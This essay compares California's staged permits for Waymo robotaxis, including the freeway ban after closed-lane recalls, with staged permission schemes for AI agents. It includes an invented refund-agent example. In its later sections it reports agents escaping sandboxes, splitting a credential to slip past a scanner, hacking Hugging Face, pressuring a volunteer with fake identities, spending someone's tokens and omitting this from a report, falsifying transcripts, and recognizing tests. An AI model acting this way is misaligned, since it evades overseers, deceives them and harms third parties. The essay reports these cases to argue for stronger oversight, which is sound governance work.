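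To return to freeways, Waymo must show that it has "taken effective corrective actions to address the deficiencies," the DMV told Engadget. It has to provide evidence that its driverless cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. The DMV will review the evidence and decide whether freeway driving can resume. The ban has no end date, and the DMV has not announced a required mileage, a set of tests or an acceptable failure rate.

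The condition is broader than the fault in the June recall, so a patch for cones alone should not satisfy it. But "other situations" could mean almost anything, and neither Waymo nor the public can tell in advance what will be enough. The DMV could reduce the uncertainty by asking for results per closure instead of per mile. Suppose Waymo's cars passed 3,000 freeway closures with safety drivers on board, and no car entered a closed lane or needed its driver to keep it out. The DMV could then be 95 percent confident that the failure rate was below about one in 1,000 closures.

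Whether one in 1,000 is good enough depends on the size of the fleet. If the cars met 100 closures a night, a car would still enter a closed lane every ten days on average. The closures would also have to differ from one another, because 3,000 trips past the same few sites would be much weaker evidence. In both April and May, several cars failed on a single day in a single metropolitan area, perhaps at the same roadworks.

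### Why only freeways

The DMV's rules of April 2026 let it bar a permit holder from one type of road without suspending the permit, and its finding concerned freeways. The best argument for restricting only freeways is speed. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car needs nearly seven times as much road to brake to a stop from 65 mph as from 25 mph. Remote staff are also less useful at freeway speeds, because a car going 65 mph covers about 950 feet in the ten seconds a person might take to look at the video and answer.

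A complete suspension would have stopped a very large service in California, on streets where Waymo crashes far less often than human drivers do. Some of its riders would have gone back to cars driven by people. The narrower ban still hurts Waymo because, as Engadget notes, trips without freeways can take longer and be less competitive with Uber or Lyft.

The distinction between freeways and other roads is less clear for the software, because city streets also have cones, lane closures and police officers directing traffic. On November 19, the day Waymo filed the closed-lane recall, it also filed one for intersections where a person controls the traffic. A Waymo had been in a collision after it followed an officer's directions and something then temporarily obstructed the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.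 Waymo had finished the software update for that problem on November 6.

A CNN analysis in June had found hundreds of incidents in which robotaxis allegedly made dangerous maneuvers, some of them at emergency road closures. Waymo replied that these were largely isolated, according to Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. The ban covers only freeways, but unusual road layouts seem to confuse the cars on city streets too. The case for leaving them there is therefore that their mistakes are usually less dangerous on city streets and their crash record is good.

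Outside California, Waymo chose to stop freeway rides to evaluate its performance. Arizona's notice procedure would have let its cars keep driving on freeways for some time in Phoenix, where the problem first appeared.

The November recall covers all 4,488 vehicles, which use either the fifth- or sixth-generation system. Rivers reports that at the end of the month the only remedy was to keep them off freeways, because Waymo had not finished the software. There was no sign by then that the DMV had lifted its ban.

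### Acting before a collision

An entry into a closed lane is a precursor, an event that can lead to harm but has not yet. The crash comparisons leave out such entries, so a regulator who waited for crash data would have acted only after a car hit something, possibly a worker on foot in a construction zone.

The absence of collisions is also weak evidence that the entries were harmless. Eleven entries without a collision are compatible with a collision risk as high as 24 percent per entry, if the entries are independent. The real risk was probably much lower, but nobody could have learned that from so few cases.

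A regulator who reacted to every near miss could keep a fleet off roads where it would have prevented crashes. Human drivers also stray into closed lanes, and the DMV's statement did not compare their rate with Waymo's. But the evidence in this case was stronger than a single near miss, because the same failure had returned after a recall and several cars could fail the same way on the same day.

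Precursors are useful to a regulator only if somebody reports them. California's mandatory reporting categories do not clearly cover a car that drives smoothly through a closed lane and hits nothing, unless the company counts it as a system failure. The public accounts do not show when the DMV learned of the eight entries that began in October. Requiring companies to report every entry into a closed road within a day or two would remove the doubt.

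### Three failures on city streets

After stopping for a school bus, Waymo's cars sometimes drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). By the time Waymo filed the recall on December 10, 2025, all the affected cars had new software.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 cars to find out whether the update had failed, and most of the violations it is examining happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place, according to The Straits Times. The NTSB is investigating a case from January 2026.

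Testing could very probably have revealed this fault. The rule is simple, the situation is common, and a company can hire a bus and park it on a closed course. But the test has to continue after the car stops, or it would pass a car that stops correctly and then leaves too early. A general mileage requirement is a poor way to find the problem, since a test car may drive thousands of miles at hours when no school buses are running. After the recall, Waymo also had recordings of real violations to check the new software against.

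**The San Francisco power outage.** Before the shutdown of December 2025, a test with one car could have shown whether it handled a dark traffic light, but not what happens when a large part of a fleet meets dark lights within the same hour and some cars stop, getting in the way of the others and of buses and emergency vehicles. Testing for that requires a simulation of the whole fleet, or a drill in which many cars meet dark lights at once and the company's staff have to respond.

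California doesn't require such a drill at any stage of its system, although a safety case should cover the company's procedures and staff. CBS News reported further traffic disruption involving Waymo's cars at San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks in 2026. The date and place were known well in advance, so Waymo could have prepared for the fireworks more easily than for a blackout.

In January 2026, a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, according to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026). NHTSA and the NTSB both opened investigations. The collision does not by itself prove a fault in the software, because even a careful driver may not be able to stop for a child who appears at the last moment.

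Testers can reproduce this kind of encounter with a child-sized dummy and parked cars, and measure when the car brakes and how fast it is going at impact. They could vary the distance until the collision became unavoidable. They would still need a standard for judging the result. A car might pass a test of prompt braking by reacting faster than a person would, but a standard based on how a cautious driver behaves outside a school might require the car to have been going more slowly before the child came into view. An official could choose the standard before granting a permit, rather than after a collision.

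### Did the staged system work?

There is a good case that the staged approach worked. Waymo drove on city streets for years, then carried employees and guests on freeways for more than a year before offering freeway rides to the public. When cars entered closed lanes in April and May, the company's own committee restricted freeway driving within a day or so. When the fault returned in the autumn, the DMV banned freeway driving and left the rest of the service alone. Both restrictions came before any reported injury from a car entering a closed lane. A rule that required perfect foresight would have kept the cars off freeways indefinitely.

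More test miles before the launch might not have helped much. At its mid-2026 pace, Waymo would have driven roughly 22 million driverless miles in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. If a tenth of those miles were on freeways, the eleven entries into closed lanes would work out to about one per 200,000 freeway miles. At that rate, a car would have an 88 percent chance of entering no closed lanes in the 25,000 miles that California now requires for a new domain. The chance would be higher if the entries came in clusters.

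Deliberate tests of closures would have been more informative than mileage, but they also have limits. Phil Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks Waymo has had trouble with details such as the gap between two cones since it moved to a system that learns driving from examples instead of following rules written by engineers. Clubic reports his view that such a system can go wrong when something familiar appears in an unusual setting. Waymo's filings neither confirm nor rule this out. If he is right, a car could pass tests on 50 arrangements of cones and still fail on another.

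This makes the original launch fairly easy to defend. The return in June is much harder to defend, because by then Waymo knew about 13 entries, had seen a new form of the failure appear after one remedy, and could design tests around the recorded cases. It resumed freeway driving nine days after it began installing the new software. It may have run thousands of simulated closures by then, but its filing includes no such results, and the public record shows no outside approval of the return. The DMV already had the power to restrict the fleet, and could have made the return to California's freeways depend on evidence in June, as it did in November.

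Waymo brought the service back in stages. For about a month after June 25, its cars drove on freeways without customers. This protected customers from a faulty repair but did little for construction workers, who faced the same cars with or without passengers. Workers are better protected by a stage with a safety driver, who can keep the car out of the closed lane.

The months after the return also show that a quiet period can be misleading. The November filing, as Rivers describes it, counts entries only from October 1, more than three months after freeway driving resumed. The June software may have worked until a later update undid part of it, the cars may have met more difficult closures in the autumn, or the growing fleet may have met more closures of every kind. Each problem would need a different remedy, and Waymo had not publicly settled on one by the end of November.

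The staged system therefore contained the fault in November but had let vehicles return to the road with it in June. California now requires the evidence that was missing in the summer, but only because the fault recurred. The DMV could make this the normal rule after a recall for dangerous driving. A company would return to the affected roads with safety drivers, and remove the drivers only after the DMV had reviewed its results in the situations that caused the recall.

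## How staged permission could be written for AI agents

Like a permit for a driverless car, a permit for an AI agent would have to specify whether a person must supervise the agent and where it may operate. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes the two. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to work without its user, and agency as the agent's capacity to act, which depends largely on its tools. An agent that runs unwatched all day but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. Another might have dozens of tools and still ask its user before every step.

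### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues grade autonomy by the role left to the user. They illustrate each level with the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests search terms and summarizes pages on request | Plans and directs all the work |
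| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does its share of the tasks | Edits the plan and takes over any task |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the research, asking for advice along the way | Pauses the agent and requests changes |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it needs a password or a sign-off | Approves or rejects |
| 5 | Observer | Delivers a finished report | Reads the logs and can switch the agent off |

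The model and its tools are the same in every row, so developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. A company doesn't have to give an agent more independence just because a new model scores better on tests.

A permit would face the most trouble at Level 4. Feng and colleagues worry that users will approve requests without thinking, that an agent may not recognize which of its actions are consequential, and that a badly aligned agent could gradually talk an inattentive user into risky approvals. Because their "user" can also be another AI agent, a permit that relies on human approval would have to specify that the approver be human.

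Other scales can use the same label differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, distinguishes scales based on the agent's performance, the agent's role and the user's role. On a scale of agents' roles, a "consultant" is an AI that helps only when a person calls on it, while Feng's consultant is a person whom a fairly independent agent asks for advice. A rule that allowed agents "up to consultant level" could therefore refer to either level.

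The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents into risk tiers, cites the SAE driving levels as proof that regulation can be based on such a scale. It adopts Feng's five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. But California's DMV decides which cars to admit using test miles, a safety case and its own judgment, not the SAE levels, and an agent scale would need to be backed by similar evidence and judgment.

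### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose a certificate that sets the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would cover one model with a specific set of prompts and tools in a specific environment. The issuer would be independent of the developer, and could be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, which evaluates AI models, or a company.

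The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case," modeled on a safety case, arguing that the agent acts at the stated level and no higher. The issuer would run its own private tests before granting the certificate. The developer would have to renew the certificate after adding a tool or moving the agent to a new environment, though the issuer could review minor changes faster.

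Renewals could come very often. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra as its most capable model in September 2026, and by the end of November its access page listed GPT-6.2 Astra. An issuer that needed two months for each review would always be certifying an old model.

An agent's level would depend on the least help it needs to succeed at a set of tasks. A tester would first run the agent with no help. If it reaches a chosen success rate on all the main tasks, it is at level 5. If not, the tester repeats the tasks with a user who only approves or rejects, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until the agent passes. This can take five rounds, so a tester may instead start at the level that seems most likely.

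The method measures how much help an agent needs, which is not quite what the certificate is meant to limit. It also treats all failures alike. With a pass mark of 95 percent, an agent that fails 5 percent of the time passes whether its failures are clumsy sentences or payments to the wrong person. Feng and colleagues claim only that an autonomy case could support a safety case. They also note that an agent that earns money after one easy approval is about as risky as one that needs no approval. A permit would therefore have to record the agent's autonomy level, what the approvals cover, and how severe its mistakes are.

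### How much independence users already give

Most people who use agents can give them more freedom without a certificate. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent.

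Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (the periods from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5 percent for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action beforehand to watching the agent and stepping in. Between August and December 2025, interventions by its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

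Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the minimum length of the longest 0.1% rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The rise was smooth, without a jump at each new model, so Anthropic thinks growing trust and more ambitious tasks explain part of it. A later Anthropic study found that average use of Claude Code was 20 hours a week, and few people could read every approval request carefully over that many hours.

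Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) that customers' software made through its public interface. Of these, 80 percent appeared to have some kind of safeguard, and 73 percent appeared to have a human involved. On the most complex tasks, 67 percent of calls had some human involvement, compared with 87 percent on the simplest. Only 0.8 percent of actions appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 in the sample, and we can't tell much from the percentage about how harmful the worst of them could be.

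These figures have weaknesses that Anthropic mostly acknowledges. Claude did the classifying and sometimes detected a human where there was none. Anthropic could not always tell real actions from simulated ones. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where people can test the result before using it.

Anthropic argues from this evidence that governments should not require a person to approve every action, because that would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It wants rules to focus on whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene. The objection to universal approval is convincing, but the study doesn't show that monitoring works as well as approving each action. A user may interrupt because they caught a dangerous mistake or because they got impatient, and 17 percent of the interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too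 much. Anthropic also sells the product that an approval requirement would slow down.

A staged permit could require approval for particular kinds of action for a limited period, then drop the requirement when the agent's record justified it. At present, Claude Code users mostly decide for themselves when they are ready to give the agent more autonomy.

### OpenAI's staged access in 2026

In spring 2026, OpenAI let some of its staff use a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's earlier tests had missed. In one case, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the rules of the public benchmark it was working on required posting them to GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the isolated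 environment that was supposed to block outside access, and posted the results on GitHub.

On another occasion, a scanner stopped the model from using a login credential. The model split the credential into two pieces, disguised them and had the program rejoin them when it ran. Each step could pass a control that checked only one action at a time.

OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, and built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user reviews it. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited internal access, and on July 20 reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks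 since.

As far as the public can see, this sequence is better than Waymo's return to freeways in June, because OpenAI described how it had tested the repair against the recorded failures. But it published no counts, and its severity ratings are open to dispute. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on the machine. The command timed out before it could run. An outside reviewer might have rated the case by what the command would have done.

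OpenAI made every decision in this case: to start, to pause, what counted as severe and when to resume.

OpenAI also decided what to stop after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. In its research clusters, it halted model runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more restricted way to execute code, then reviewed the workloads one by one, according to OpenAI. This is the 2026 case closest to the California DMV's freeway ban, although OpenAI imposed the halt on itself.

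On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical," a level in the company's safety framework. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for a general release but limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported.

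OpenAI supported its decision with tests. Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests designed to get around its training, compared with 59 percent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations with the production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted bait systems outside its task 56 percent of the time, and Astra never did. The announcement does not give the number of simulations. If there were 50, Astra's true rate could still be as high as about 6 percent.

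Wider access was supposed to come through Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity program. Its Blue tier is for general defensive work, and its Red tier is for advanced security testing, including work with specialized models. At the end of November, according to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra still kept its standard safeguards for users with only Blue approval. To get fewer refusals, a user needed to belong to an organization with Red approval, and individuals cannot apply for that. Red also has to be switched on for Astra. The most specialized model, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced on November 5, requires a further approval and a verified security setup.

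Before anyone can use these features, OpenAI has to approve the organization, an administrator there has to enable access for particular staff or projects, and the user has to turn the features on. OpenAI bases its approval mainly on the applicant's identity, trustworthiness, intended use, and risk, and on how much the applicant could help to strengthen cybersecurity. This resembles a driver's license more than a vehicle permit, because a customer doesn't earn wider access by showing that the agent has completed 10,000 tasks without leaving its scope.

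OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the outcome. It regards sales for defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026). Delaying a release therefore costs it money, which makes its delays more credible but also puts it under pressure to conclude that the safeguards are good enough.

The US government had more influence over the release of GPT-5.6 Sol in June. At its request, OpenAI first gave access to a small group of trusted partners it had identified to the government. Officials approved access customer by customer, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web (2026). OpenAI went along but did not want this to become the "long-term default," Fortune (2026) reported. Government control does not by itself make access depend on evidence, because a list of approved customers does not specify what a model must do before more people can use it.

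### The permit translated part by part

Each part of a vehicle permit has a rough counterpart for agents, and companies or researchers have tried or proposed most of these counterparts. The security-testing example in the table comes from Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026).

| Vehicle permit | Agent permit | Nearest example |
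|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | Scope of authority | Certificate tied to stated tools and environment (Feng and colleagues) |
| Safety driver | A person who approves actions before they take effect | Claude Code's default setting; engineers who review an agent's patches before merging them |
| Test miles | Logged tasks, spread over the whole scope | Assisted test runs (Feng and colleagues) |
| Safety case | Safety case that includes an autonomy case | Proposed by Feng and colleagues |
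| Crash reports | Incident reports, including attempts that a control blocked | OpenAI's July account of its long-horizon model |
| Geographic limits | Technical access limits: accounts, keys and network rules | Daybreak's limits on which applications and endpoints its testing agents can reach |
| Freeway ban | Removal of one class of action | OpenAI's halt to runs with code execution or internet tools |
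| Amendment for a larger domain | New review when the model, tools or environment changes | Certificate renewal (Feng and colleagues) |

An agent's technical limits should match its scope of authority. The scope is what the agent is allowed to do, and the limits make it hard to do anything else. California similarly requires a company to certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside their domain. OpenAI's sandbox was a technical limit, and the model got through it, so someone has to test the limits as well as the agent.

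Logged tasks are much easier to accumulate than miles. An agent might complete 50,000 simple tasks in a day, so a raw count would be even weaker evidence than it is for cars. The log has to cover the rare and difficult tasks, over a period long enough for them to occur.

Incident reports are the least developed part. OpenAI chose what to publish about its long-horizon model and when, whereas companies with driverless cars must report certain crashes to NHTSA. (Several of the pairings are loose for other reasons, since an agent's surroundings change faster than a street does.)

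### A worked example: an agent that pays refunds

The following example is the author's own construction. The company is imaginary, and the thresholds illustrate a method rather than an established standard.

An online retailer pays 1,000 refunds a day. About 600 are for $50 or less, 300 are between $50 and $300, and 100 are larger. The retailer wants an agent to take over part of this work. At every stage, people continue to handle refunds above $300, all refusals and any request to send money to a new account.

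The company first grades mistakes by severity:

- A minor error is a wrong payment that costs the company or the customer $50 or less.
- A serious error costs more than $50, counting linked payments together, or shows one customer's data to another.
- A critical error is a payment to a new account, the use of a system outside the agent's scope, or an attempt to get around a control, even if the control holds.

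| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to enter | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shadow | Read orders and recommend a decision, which staff don't see before making their own | 500 past requests with no critical error | Head of customer service |
| 2. Approval | Prepare refunds up to $300; a person approves each one | 5,000 comparisons over at least 30 days; no more errors of any grade than staff make; no critical errors | Heads of customer service and security |
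| 3. Small refunds | Pay up to $50 alone; a person approves the rest | 30,000 approved small refunds with no serious or critical error; approvers catch 95 percent of planted errors | Finance director, after internal audit checks the logs |
| 4. Larger refunds | Pay up to $300 alone | 30,000 approved refunds of $50 to $300 and 6,000 audited small ones, all with no serious or critical error; one holiday season | Finance director and chief executive, after a second audit |

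In the shadow stage, staff decide without seeing the agent's recommendation because otherwise they might simply agree with it. A second person reviews each disagreement, since the agent may be right and the employee wrong.

At the approval stage, someone has to check 900 refunds a day, which takes seven and a half hours at 30 seconds each. That workload is likely to produce the thoughtless approvals that Feng and colleagues fear, so the company plants 300 wrong refunds among the real ones and counts how many the approvers catch. The payment system blocks the planted refunds even if someone approves them.

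How much a clean record shows depends on the catch rate. If approvers catch a share *d* of serious errors and find none in *n* refunds, the company can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below about 3/(*dn*). With 30,000 refunds and a catch rate of 95 percent, the limit is about one serious error in 9,500 refunds. If the approvers catch only half, it is one in 5,000. The agent would pay 600 small refunds a day on its own, so even the lower limit allows a serious error about every 16 days. Before signing, the finance director has to decide whether the company can accept that.

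The 30,000 small refunds take 50 days. The company then needs another 100 days in stage 3 for the larger ones. During those 100 days, it also audits a random 10 percent of the refunds that the agent pays alone, which gives 6,000 checks. If the auditors miss nothing and find no serious errors, they can rule out only a serious error rate above one in 2,000, so the company learns less about small refunds after it stops approving them. Complaints can reveal some errors in the unaudited refunds, but customers who receive too much money seldom complain.

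A supplier's own tests can help in choosing a model but cannot replace this record. OpenAI reports that, in difficult business scenarios, Astra produced unintended outcomes such as exposing confidential information or deleting data 89 percent less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. If the error rate had been one in ten, an 89 percent reduction would still leave about one in 90.

The agent's payment account enforces the limits, so they don't depend on the agent following instructions. The limits must apply to the total for each order. Otherwise the agent could split a $150 refund into three payments of $50, much as OpenAI's model split a credential into pieces to get it past the scanner.

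The company sets the triggers for narrowing in advance:

- After one critical error, the agent loses access to payments immediately and returns to stage 1.
- After two serious errors with the same cause in 30 days, or five minor ones in a day, the agent loses the kind of refund involved.
- If payments in any hour exceed twice the normal amount, the payment system pauses the agent without waiting for a person.
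- After a change of model or tools, the agent returns to stage 2 for at least 3,000 refunds.

Any supervisor on duty can narrow the agent's authority, but only the people who signed for a stage can restore it. The team that built the agent cannot sign for any stage. In Feng's terms, the agent is at level 4 in stages 2, 3 and 4, because it works alone until it needs an approval. The finance director could not tell from the level which refunds the agent could pay.

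Suppose the warehouse system fails for an evening six weeks into stage 3. The next morning, the accounts team finds that the agent has paid 14 refunds twice, because returns it had already handled still appeared as open. The average refund was $40, so the company has lost $560. Each error is minor, but all have the same cause. A supervisor narrows the agent's scope to exclude refunds on orders whose return is unconfirmed, and the agent continues to pay the others.

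To restore that permission, the engineers replay the 14 cases and several hundred variations, including outages that start or end halfway through a refund. The agent then prepares the next 1,000 refunds of this kind for a person to approve. If the approvers find no repetition, internal audit checks the log and the finance director signs again.

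## Where the comparison between vehicles and AI agents holds and where it fails

The vehicle precedent is much more useful for agents like the imaginary refund agent than for many real ones. The refund agent works through a payment account that can block a transfer, and the retailer can compare the agent's mistakes with those its staff make in the same job. Many real agents can reach far more systems than their task requires, and nobody knows how often a person would get the same task wrong.

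### What carries over

An organization can restrict an agent's authority in one respect at a time, as the DMV did when it barred Waymo from freeways but left its other service unchanged. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) separate agency from autonomy, as Feng and colleagues do. They propose six ways to adjust them, including checkpoints, restrictions on particular tools, and escalation.

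*SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) adapts the operating domain to agents that defend computer networks. An agent that wrongly decides it must contain an attack can disrupt a critical service, so the paper would let it act alone only if its actions have clear bounds and people can interrupt them, recover from them and reconstruct them from evidence. Vehicle permits have no close counterpart to the recovery requirement, since nobody can undo a collision. Many of an agent's actions are reversible, so its permit could be stricter on this point.

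The DMV's procedure for amending a permit also has a counterpart for AI agents. An update that gives an agent a new source of data, lets it take a new kind of action or reduces human oversight can change its legal position, according to Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026). A retailer might accept an agent that checks order status but want to assess a refund feature separately. If the retailer buys the agent from a supplier, however, the contract may let the supplier add features at will, so the retailer would need a right to refuse them.

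Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report critical incidents, as Tam explains in *United States*, a lawyer's review of the new rules.

The comparison also holds for the use of evidence gathered under supervision. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) ties each move toward autonomy to demonstrated reliability. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) proposes that a developer submit a list of permitted actions and evidence that the agent is safe over shorter sequences of them. A regulator would then decide how long a sequence the agent could carry out on its own.

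Short sequences of actions can be a misleading guide to long ones, however. If an agent makes a serious mistake in one action out of 1,000, and the mistakes are independent, it has a 98 percent chance of completing 20 actions without a serious mistake, but only a 37 percent chance of completing 1,000. Some failures may also appear only in long runs, as OpenAI found with its long-horizon model. A permit could limit how many actions an agent takes between human checks and raise that limit gradually.

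### An agent can leave its map

A car can leave its permitted area only by driving out, in public and at the speed of traffic, whereas an AI agent with network access can reach a stranger's computer almost instantly, as several did in 2026.

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July first got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation communicated with one another, and about 700 joined the attack.

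In a separate incident the same month, agents in a cybersecurity test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the most serious case, an agent created fake identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused. By early October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026).

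The July agents were working on hacking problems with some safeguards off. AISI has seen no clear indication of similar activity outside tests, and its investigation found no real-world harm. A smaller case is more relevant to everyday permits because the task was ordinary programming. On June 26, an OpenAI research agent needed tokens on a digital-currency test network, found someone else's wallet and spent some of the tokens in it. The agent had considered whether this was wrong and decided that worthless, apparently abandoned tokens were fair to use, according to Kiến Thức's *AI OpenAI tự biện minh rồi lấy tiền từ ví crypto lạ*. It also left the spending out of its report, as Ofonagoro (2026) noted in *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission*. OpenAI discovered the spending three months later.

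The best reply to this objection is that engineers can build the boundary into the network instead of relying on instructions. A manager at the security company Forescout writes in TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* that in some of the year's incidents, "the instructions described one set of boundaries while the technology enforced another." AISI deliberately left internet access open in its test, although it used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations. It also had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. A refund agent that can reach only an order system and a capped payment account has far fewer ways to go wrong.

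But OpenAI had a technical barrier, and its agents got through it. Testers would therefore have to attack the barrier again for each more capable model.

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* argues that an agent is not fit for deployment if its possible actions are so open-ended that nobody can ensure each one is safe. That would exclude many agents already in use, including any that can browse every website and run any code. The vehicle permit model doesn't work for these agents, because a regulator has no real operating domain to approve. For an agent behind a tested barrier, regulators would only need a stricter version of California's rule for keeping cars inside their domain.

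It now looks unwise to let an agent count its own actions and stop at the limit, as the same proposal suggests. METR found that agents had successfully falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. Cruise employees had the full video and failed to point out the dragging, but an agent's record may be wrong before any employee sees it. The company therefore has to keep the log and the counter where the agent cannot change them.

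Companies also need to notice a breach much faster. OpenAI took about a week to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). AISI stopped its test within an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun three days before. California alleges that OpenAI detected an escape within minutes in a September incident, but that the run continued for two more hours until people intervened. An agent permit should therefore require the run to stop automatically when a breach is detected.

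### Benchmarks and countable failures

Researchers can compare Waymo with human drivers because police reports and mileage estimates exist for both. Most agent tasks have no such records. Nobody knows how many serious mistakes a human assistant makes per 1,000 emails, or how to compare a rude reply with one that reveals a client's secret.

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) warns that without common metrics, regulators would have only broad categories, which could be too strict or too loose. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, and that no standard method exists for assessing a "generic" vehicle. A general-purpose agent is closer to the generic vehicle than to a particular aircraft design.

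Even counting AI agents' failures is difficult. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that it had failed to protect the public from its systems' hacking abilities. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents but told investigators of more than 80. These incidents were not necessarily successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. The two totals could also differ because there is no agreed definition of losing control.

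In AISI's test, the number of incidents depends on how an incident is defined. The 19 out-of-scope actions came from 10 of 122 runs and mostly belonged to one sustained effort, so a regulator could reasonably record one incident, 10 or 19. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of the actions. It went out of scope in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 percent, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. Some agents used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs were not independent and these rates are a poor guide to how either model would behave elsewhere.

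For many jobs, a company can build its own benchmark, as researchers had to do for driving. An accounts department could compare an agent with its staff on past invoices, as the retailer does with refunds. The lack of an existing benchmark therefore limits a permit to one task with known right and wrong outcomes, but it is a much more serious obstacle to a permit for an agent that may do anything its user asks.

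Someone would still have to collect results across companies. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* quoted an expert who said that there was no centralized database of AI incidents, so companies were missing a chance to find shared causes. A useful report would give the number of tasks as well as the number of failures, just as a crash count needs mileage.

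### Models that recognize a test

Language models can often detect when they are being tested, and if they behave better as a result, the test will make them look safer than they are. Nothing suggests that Waymo's software detects tests and drives more carefully during them.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, reported in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming (covertly working against the people in charge). Anthropic found later that year that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned suspicions of being evaluated in 20 percent of cases early in training and 80 percent by the end. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports both findings. The percentages are minimums because they include only suspicions that a model put into words.

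Li and colleagues measured more directly how well models can tell evaluations from real use. They collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which was which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model tested did best.

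The researchers asked the models directly, and they treat the result as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. They did not measure whether the models act on what they notice. They also assumed that the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked.

If an agent completes 1,000 realistic test tasks without a violation, the regulator can be 95 percent confident that its true violation rate is below about 0.3 percent. But if the agent recognized 800 of the tasks as tests, and always behaves well when it recognizes a test, the regulator can learn only from the other 200, and the limit rises to 1.5 percent. Li and colleagues recommend that developers report how recognizable each test is alongside its results.

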